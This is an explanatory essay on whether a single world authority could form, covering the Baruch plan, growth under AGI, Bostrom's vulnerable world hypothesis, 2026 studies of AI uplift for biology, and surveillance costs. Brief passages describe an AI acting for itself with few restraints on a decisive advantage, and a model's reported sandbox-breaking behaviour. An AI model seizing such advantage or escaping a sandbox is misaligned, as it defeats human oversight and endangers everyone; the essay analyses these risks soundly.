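In March 1946, while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a group of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed international control of atomic energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report argued that inspectors could not reliably stop a country from diverting material from its own plants to bombs, so an international body should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then not need to guess at a country's intentions, because any national plant of that kind would be a violation.

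The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, beginning with raw materials, and would license and inspect the rest. Its staff would have access to every country. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

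Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and objected to the proposed inspection powers. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, which the Soviet Union never gave, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

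Both sides had reason to fear going first. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. It would also have had to trust a United Nations in which most members sided with Washington. Under Gromyko's plan the United States would have given up its bombs in return for a promise. Besides, Stalin was determined to have the bomb.

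The monopoly gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. In 1946 it had only a handful of bombs, the Soviet army occupied much of central Europe, and everyone expected the monopoly to end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that a more single-minded power might have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any Soviet bomb programme, or offered to give up its monopoly in return for a strong world government without a veto. Baruch asked for much less, an authority that would have controlled one technology and could not have levied taxes or allocated territory. Even the nearest historical attempt at a singleton therefore fell well short of one.

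### Conquest

A conqueror would have to defeat everyone else without suffering losses it couldn't bear, and then keep what it had won. Assadi thinks this could become possible, even if relative wealth changed little, if technology came to favour attack. For example, if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world. Conquest might also become possible if a country kept growing while its rivals stagnated for a long time.

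At present nuclear weapons make conquest very unattractive. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output could have considerable leverage over a coalition with the other 95 per cent. Nuclear weapons also make voluntary union less urgent. Wendt cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's observation that a person in Hobbes's state of nature might kill a neighbour and survive, whereas a state that attacks a nuclear power should expect to be destroyed. States may therefore prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

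The chiefdoms Carneiro describes show why conquests are hard to hold. The paramount chief of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left defeated chiefs in office because it was convenient. Around 1560 one of them stopped paying tribute, and Coosa had to ask visiting Spaniards for help. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced the local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons, which made his chiefdom more stable. A ruler of the whole world would need far more loyal deputies than any family could supply, though obedient machines might fill that role.

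### One country outgrowing the rest

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has a lead in technology or other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, asks whether a country could gain this advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Forethought calls its answer speculative and doesn't address whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

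Two countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could change this. A country could then turn output into more machine workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. In Forethought's simple formula, a country's output at time t is

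Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose that two economies begin with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and that the larger initially grows by 3 per cent a year and the smaller by 2. The larger has 69 per cent after 20 years, 86 per cent after 30 and 98 per cent after 33. A few months later the formula gives it infinite output, so physical limits would have to slow it down before then.

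Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that nobody should be highly confident that such growth will happen.

If other countries trade freely with one another, a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would in effect be a single economy three times as large, and would outgrow the United States. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach more than half, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. That figure is about right if the eightfold rise is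 in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, rather than in the American share itself, which cannot rise eightfold from 25 per cent.

Assadi uses a larger estimate for Britain, from about 1 to about 15 per cent, and imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. The same ratio method gives only about 75 per cent, which is still well over half. But Britain never came close to ruling the world, and other countries soon industrialised too.

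A country that cut itself off would also lose essential imports, such as advanced computer chips, which no country can make alone. Forethought replies that if everyone's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it could make up the loss quickly. A group of allies would have an easier time, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

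Forethought takes imitation more seriously. Followers can copy what leaders have to invent, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn a lot by, for example, telling German workers how to make better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there.

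A government could forbid such sales, but this would make its own companies poorer and might drive their customers to China. Forethought thinks a ban would take a large, well-coordinated effort. It considers the most plausible candidates to be a US-led bloc that extends its chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind, or a small group that has used AI to seize power. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects imitation to become harder. Once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. But a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

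The members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so some members might refuse to take part. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

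Space offers another source of growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of most of the rest would be far richer than all the others. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might take only 60 per cent of the new resources. In that case, expansion into space could make an existing lead permanent but could not create one.

### A decisive lead in AI

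An AI lead could also give one actor superior weapons or let it disable its rivals' defences, even if its economy had not outgrown theirs. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project gets far enough ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had begun. If it took decades, several projects would advance together and none would gain a sufficient lead. Either outcome is possible for timescales in between. The leader must also be willing to use its advantage. Bostrom thinks that human governments often hold back because they fear failure, face opposition at home or have moral objections, and that an AI system acting for itself might have fewer such restraints.

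By 2026 no developer had a lead of this kind. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's best model 58 on its index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that September. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46 for a model that anyone can download.

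These scores do not measure how many months separate the developers, but a lead of a given length now means more than it once did. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the AI of a developer one year ahead could complete tasks about eight times as long as its rival's could. That would be a large commercial advantage, but nobody has shown that it could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

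Forethought considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company had the only advanced AI, owned $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital, and expected its monopoly to last another nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, compared with the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns now. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to overtake everyone else, even if their capital didn't grow. Forethought has since come to think that faster growth is more plausible. The company would also need governments to leave it alone throughout.

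Power could become concentrated without any such boom. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worst case in which a few AI companies, closely tied to the security services of the United States and China, take over much of the world economy even though total output shrinks. They could cripple a country by withdrawing the AI it depends on. Carvalho says this depends on how easily competitors can catch up. Because the companies are in two rival countries, the scenario would not by itself produce a singleton.

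### Cryptography, distance and the time available

Bostrom says cryptography could make a singleton less likely, at least one that relies on strong central control. A ruler who cannot read messages or trace payments will find it harder to tax people and discover plots. Encryption would be much less of an obstacle to a singleton based on shared values. Assadi thinks cryptography could also help independent states cooperate. A state might one day use it to prove one fact about its forces without revealing anything else, or to deposit money that it would lose if it broke a treaty. States that could trust one another in this way would have less need for a singleton.

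Distance may be a more lasting obstacle. In Carneiro's terms, the Earth is now a closed valley, but space would again give people somewhere to flee. There is no singleton while independent colonies are within reach. Assadi mentions that the geometry or physics of space may also favour defence. Colonies that started under a single authority might stay under it, so it matters whether a singleton forms before people spread out.

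This affects how to read "more likely true than not". If the chance of a singleton forming were 1 per cent per century, the cumulative chance would pass 50 per cent after about 6,900 years, provided that humanity lasted that long. But if independent settlements in space ended the opportunity after 500 years, the cumulative chance would reach only about 5 per cent. Passing 50 per cent by then would require a chance of about 13 per cent per century. The dates from the long historical trend, between 3700 and 5000, would all come too late. Anyone who expects early settlement of space and still agrees with Bostrom must therefore put most of the probability on something faster, such as a catastrophe that frightens states into union or a lead in AI that nobody can close in time.

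## Could an invention make today's world order unsurvivable?

The catastrophe that frightens states into uniting might begin with an invention. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Each ball is a discovery or technology. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some in various shades of grey. Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people haven't been especially careful about what they invent.

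Bostrom's main illustration comes from nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Telling other physicists why they should stop publishing would have spread the idea, but without a reason to stop they would have carried on and found it themselves. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason. It could ban glass, but broken pieces would remain for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious blow up many cities, and the authorities execute people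 for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for today's world order, which he says has three features.

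Preventive policing is limited, because no state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Global governance is limited too, because the world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when states believe their vital security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

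Bostrom counts an event as civilizational devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be roughly 1.2 billion of the about 8.2 billion people alive. That is more than twice the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. Someone who distrusts both might still accept them to avoid a nuclear holocaust.

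The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability can close if somebody invents an affordable defence, and the world can protect itself by changing the conditions that make the technology dangerous. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks the evidence doesn't justify confidence that it is false. Like Wendt's prediction of a world state, the hypothesis has no date, so no number of safe years could refute it.

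### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the battery-and-glass bomb, or "easy nukes", a Type-1 vulnerability. A technology of this type is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. If a single attack does more damage, the technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, only one group would need to succeed, and Bostrom would expect devastation within a few years.

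In a Type-2a vulnerability, such as a "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after any nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Suppose that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, and that one explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area. Only the side that struck first would then have survived more or less intact. Each government would have had to worry that the other might attack out of fear as well as malice, which is Hobbes's reason for anticipation on a much larger scale. Even without these changes the danger may have been great. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz have argued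 that the risk was always very low.

"Worse global warming" is Bostrom's example of a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He also imagines an action that saves each person a fixed share of their income but ruins civilization if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

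Type-0 covers accidents. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. In 1954 the designers of another American bomb, Castle Bravo, predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation. Bostrom's own example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysts give this a negligible chance, but their analysis could also contain a hidden error. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. If the wartime scientists had known of a 1 per cent risk and tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first, he would call the resulting catastrophe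 Type-2a.

### Which remedy fits which danger

Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is more realistic, but where attack has a lasting advantage over defense, this only delays the danger. He therefore concentrates on the two weaknesses in how the world is governed.

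| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, easy nukes | Stops attackers before they act | Makes reluctant states police their own people | Policing, or both if some states refuse |
| Type-2a, safe first strike | Does little, and may make things worse | Stops states from attacking or arming | Global governance |
| Type-2b, worse global warming | Helps if the harmful acts are hard to see | Makes every state adopt and keep the rules | Global governance, sometimes both |
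| Type-0, surprising strangelets | Does little | Could make everyone wait if somebody notices the risk | Neither reliably |

The policing needed to contain a Type-1 vulnerability leads to something like a singleton. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everybody, even a well-governed one that refused surveillance because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would want to force it to comply and would need the power to do so.

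Surveillance at home could protect every country from terrorists and still make a Type-2a vulnerability worse by making the world more likely to destroy itself in a war. The danger in this case comes from the governments doing the watching. A state that controls its population perfectly can still launch a first strike. It can also raise taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda more effectively, and Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on these abilities. He allows that surveillance might make disarmament treaties easier to verify. But as long as states have no reliable way to settle their disputes, he finds it just as plausible that stronger policing at home would do more harm than good.

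Bostrom also doesn't trust governments to cooperate even when a danger is obvious. During the Cold War, everyone accepted that the nuclear threat was real, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort, the superpowers had achieved only limited disarmament.

### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

A very small chance that any one person will act can become a large chance that somebody will. Suppose that everyone capable of causing a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing it, and that they act independently. With N capable people, the chance that at least one of them acts in a given year is

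P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Capable people | Chance that someone acts within a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If a thousand people are capable of destroying civilization, the chance that it is destroyed within a century is below 10 per cent, but if a million are, it would be very unlikely to last ten years. The risk is higher because a thousand times as many people can act, not because the average person is more malicious.

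The rate of one in a million is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred succeeded, a million capable people would still produce a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, which compounds to 63 per cent over a century. The formula also treats attempts as independent, although a first attack might inspire imitators.

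The table is for the case in which a single act is enough to reach Bostrom's threshold. A weapon that killed a million people at a time would have to be used successfully about 1,200 times to reach it by deaths alone. But if a billion people could make the weapon and one in a million of them used it each year, there would be a thousand attacks a year, and the threshold would be reached in a little over a year. This is why easy nukes would count as a vulnerability even though no single bomb could end civilization.

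Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy things, would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the residual then saves the world only if the required number lies between half the original residual and all of it. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, and there are six steps, so the chance is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent. If the range runs only from one to a thousand, there are three steps and the chance is 10 per cent.

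Screening can work better in the first few years of a new technology if only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, because an employer can check a few thousand applicants much more closely than a government can check everybody.

### How many people want mass death, and could they cause it?

Critics can reply that hardly anyone wants mass death. Most people who use violence want things such as money, territory or a change of government, which they could not enjoy if civilization collapsed. Governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and they may struggle to recruit competent help.

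Bostrom argues that for almost any act, a large enough population will include someone who does it, out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what happens. Not all of these people need to want the end of the world. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, an extortionist who meant to destroy only one city would still add to the total destruction.

Such groups have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks either group would probably have used them. Aum had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack are not known to have killed anyone. Its worst attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed 13 people. A Type-1 technology would by definition make mass destruction much easier, so we can't infer much from Aum's failure with 1990s technology about what a similar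 group could do later.

Hanson, in his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage. Many people in the technology world claim that guns, germs, computer hacking and so on have this effect, but he has yet to see anyone produce a data series that shows it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

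This is good evidence that the world has not been sliding steadily towards a Type-1 vulnerability, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which allows for a sudden jump. Someone looking at a chart of lethality per dollar in 1932 could not have told whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make. Cost per weapon can also mislead because, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay to develop it.

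Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he worries that planning around unlikely extremes will likewise lead to bad policy. For every extreme scenario that favours more government, someone can think of another that favours less, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He adds that policymakers have handled extreme scenarios badly before, as with nanotechnology. Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong government and says almost nothing about its dangers, on the ground that people already know them. Hanson thinks there may be unfamiliar dangers as well. Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and he says his argument supports surveillance and global governance only in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

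Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* raises a difficulty within Bostrom's own scheme, that repression may add people to the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysics graduate in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If heavier surveillance gradually turned into tyranny, it could radicalize more people, and governments might respond with still heavier surveillance.

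Suppose that a million people are capable of causing a catastrophe and that, on average, one of them attempts it each year. Surveillance that stops 90 per cent of attempts reduces the yearly risk from 63 to about 10 per cent. If the repression triples the number of people who want to attack, the risk rises back to 26 per cent, and a tenfold increase would cancel the benefit. Surveillance that stops 99 per cent of attempts would still reduce the risk unless that number grew a hundredfold. The objection that repression creates more attackers is therefore strongest against a system that is intrusive but only moderately effective.

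Ćirković's evidence is a novel, supported by general writing on totalitarianism, so the size of the effect is unknown. He describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that very intrusive surveillance might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough. He would rather start with deradicalization and a map of possible technologies that shows where the black balls are. But such a map would run into Szilard's problem, because attackers could also use it to find them.

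### AI and biological weapons in 2026

The most discussed candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability today is AI that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If it worked, the ability to make one might spread from a limited group of specialists to a sizeable share of chatbot users.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The chatbots ran without the safety filters that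 normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used the chatbots.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five people without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better in most individual tasks and tended to get further before giving up. When the researchers pooled all the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

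The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some steps a real attacker would have to take, such as setting up a laboratory. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case for the newest AI.

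AI helped much more with work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Experts without AI had attempted four of these sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI systems often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the best answers the systems could give.

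One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat records of the 2025 trial and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers, so part of the protection seen in that trial may already be gone. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent such attacks, produced both analyses, the first with the research institute RAND. Neither tested novices using newer models in a laboratory.

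No comparable laboratory trial of newer models seems to have appeared by November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices wrote a plan on paper, some using the company's new model, Beam, and others using an existing model, Kimi K3. The study was too small for a statistically significant result, and because it compared two AI models, it could not show how much either helps compared with having no AI. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes stricter criteria for such studies, including limits on participants' prior training and evidence that AI helps with several stages of an attack.

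Developers also judge their own models against thresholds. Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, which are closer to Bostrom's idea of devastation than most known diseases. In November 2026 the company decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce expert teams' work with the model without using it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's proposal has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had revised the threshold in August, which makes judgments from before and after the revision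 harder to compare.

These judgments depend on safeguards as well as on what a model can do. The public version of the new model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that organisations must apply to use the less restricted version. This limits the number of capable people only while the blocks work and no equally good model is available without them. Safeguards can also lapse by mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month lapse of this kind and downgraded its assessment from February.

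The suspicious users that Anthropic has reported were scientists, not novices. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the company said in September 2026 that it had blocked them for using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026) counts five cases and notes that the researchers' intentions are uncertain, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. It also quotes Filippa Lentzos, an international security specialist at King's College London, who says that AI used in this way amplifies expertise but does not remove the need for it. In a *New York Times* analysis relayed by enikos.gr (2026), the synthetic biologist Drew Endy similarly thinks that today's chatbots have had a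 relatively limited effect on the risk, but that models built specially for biology could change this.

If Lentzos and Endy are right, AI currently makes a fairly small group of trained people more capable, and the yearly risk is nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Employers and suppliers can still screen a group that small. Before the 2025 trial, a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to complete the core sequence. If a new trial with current models came close to that figure, screening would no longer be enough.

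## Could worldwide surveillance stop a few people from causing mass destruction?

If almost anybody could cause a catastrophe, screening would no longer be enough, and Bostrom finds that secrecy, controls on materials and the threat of punishment are also too weak. The remaining option is to detect plotters and stop them while they are still preparing.

Whether surveillance could prevent mass destruction depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from everyday activities. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could probably contain much of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He illustrates very intensive surveillance with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon.

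### The High-tech Panopticon

The original panopticon is a prison design that the philosopher Michel Foucault wrote about. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) describes a ring of cells around a watchtower with a light so bright that the prisoners can't see whether anyone is inside. They feel watched all the time because somebody might be watching. In Bostrom's version, the watching really is continuous.

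1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag encrypts video and sound and uploads them continuously.
3. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
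4. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police team. Police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings.
6. Software and human supervisors monitor everything the officers do, to prevent abuse. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them.

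Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose and says that the details, such as using a necklace rather than glasses, are only for illustration. The vignette shows what full coverage would take, and he doesn't recommend building it. He points out that encryption would not protect anyone from such a system, because the cameras would see whatever people typed and read.

Bostrom imagines two ways a society might end up with such surveillance. One is a gradual drift, in which people accept each new form of monitoring because it is convenient or helps to catch child abusers, until full surveillance is only a small step away. The other is a crash programme after a terrible attack, which might come too late because he expects a reliable system to take many years to build.

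### One country that refuses

Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass destruction (Bostrom thinks this may be an underestimate) and every country adopts the system except one with 80 million people. That country would have about 80 plotters whom nobody is watching. If each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 per cent. Plotters from elsewhere could also move there, since emigrating is not suspicious in itself.

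If a single engineered disease could kill billions, countries that gave up their privacy would gain almost nothing as long as one other country refused surveillance. Bostrom therefore ties surveillance to global enforcement. The argument is weaker for weapons whose damage stays local. A country that refused surveillance and then lost its cities to home-made nuclear bombs would mostly harm itself, unless its residents took their bombs abroad.

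Bostrom says that one superpower able to impose the system on everybody else in an emergency would be enough to address this danger, even without a world government. He adds that if one actor had that much power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably exist already.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.6 billion people alive when he was writing, that would have been about $1.06 trillion a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2018 at $87.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $132.7 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost is 1.2 per cent of the first figure and 0.8 per cent of the second, so the claim was true only at purchasing power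 parity. Purchasing power parity suits the wages of local officers, but market exchange rates are more appropriate for chips and data centres, which cost much the same everywhere.

The world economy has since grown enough for the claim to hold on both measures. At $140 each, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion. That is 0.9 per cent of the world output that the IMF projects for 2026 at market rates, and 0.5 per cent at purchasing power parity. Part of that growth is inflation, though, which would also raise the cost of the system.

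At recent AI prices, Bostrom's $140 would probably not yet cover even the machine classification. AI models process data in units called tokens. In 2026 Google charged $0.30 per million tokens of video for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives a default of 70 tokens per frame for one group of models. At one frame a second, a year of video would come to 2.2 billion tokens and cost about $660. Sound would add about $300, at the 32 tokens a second that Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes from Google's documentation. The total of roughly $965 is nearly seven times Bostrom's figure, and for 8.2 billion people it would come to about 6 per cent of world output at market exchange rates.

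That would pay for one camera, but the freedom tag has several. The same documentation warns that at one frame a second, a model may miss details of fast action. Google's model for live conversation, which responds immediately, costs $0.002 a minute for video and $0.005 a minute for sound. Running it all year would cost about $3,700 per person, and covering everyone would take nearly a quarter of world output.

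A government could pay much less. List prices include the seller's profit, people spend a third of their lives asleep, and a simple program in the tag could discard uneventful footage. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists an older Google model at $0.10 per million tokens, which would cut the cost of the pictures to about $220 if it used the same number of tokens. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* describes a method in which the model processes only selected parts of a video. At best, this would cut the cost of the pictures from $660 to $80. But one test of the method used questions about hour-long recordings, and it is easier to skip footage when you know what you are looking for.

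If prices fall another sevenfold, one camera and a microphone per person would cost about $140. Governments would still have to pay for the tags, the network and the officers. But Bostrom thinks the system might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He also mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. If the list had 8 million names, even the $3,700 service would cost only about $30 billion a year, but it would be difficult to get the right names onto the list.

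### Finding 8,000 people among 8 billion

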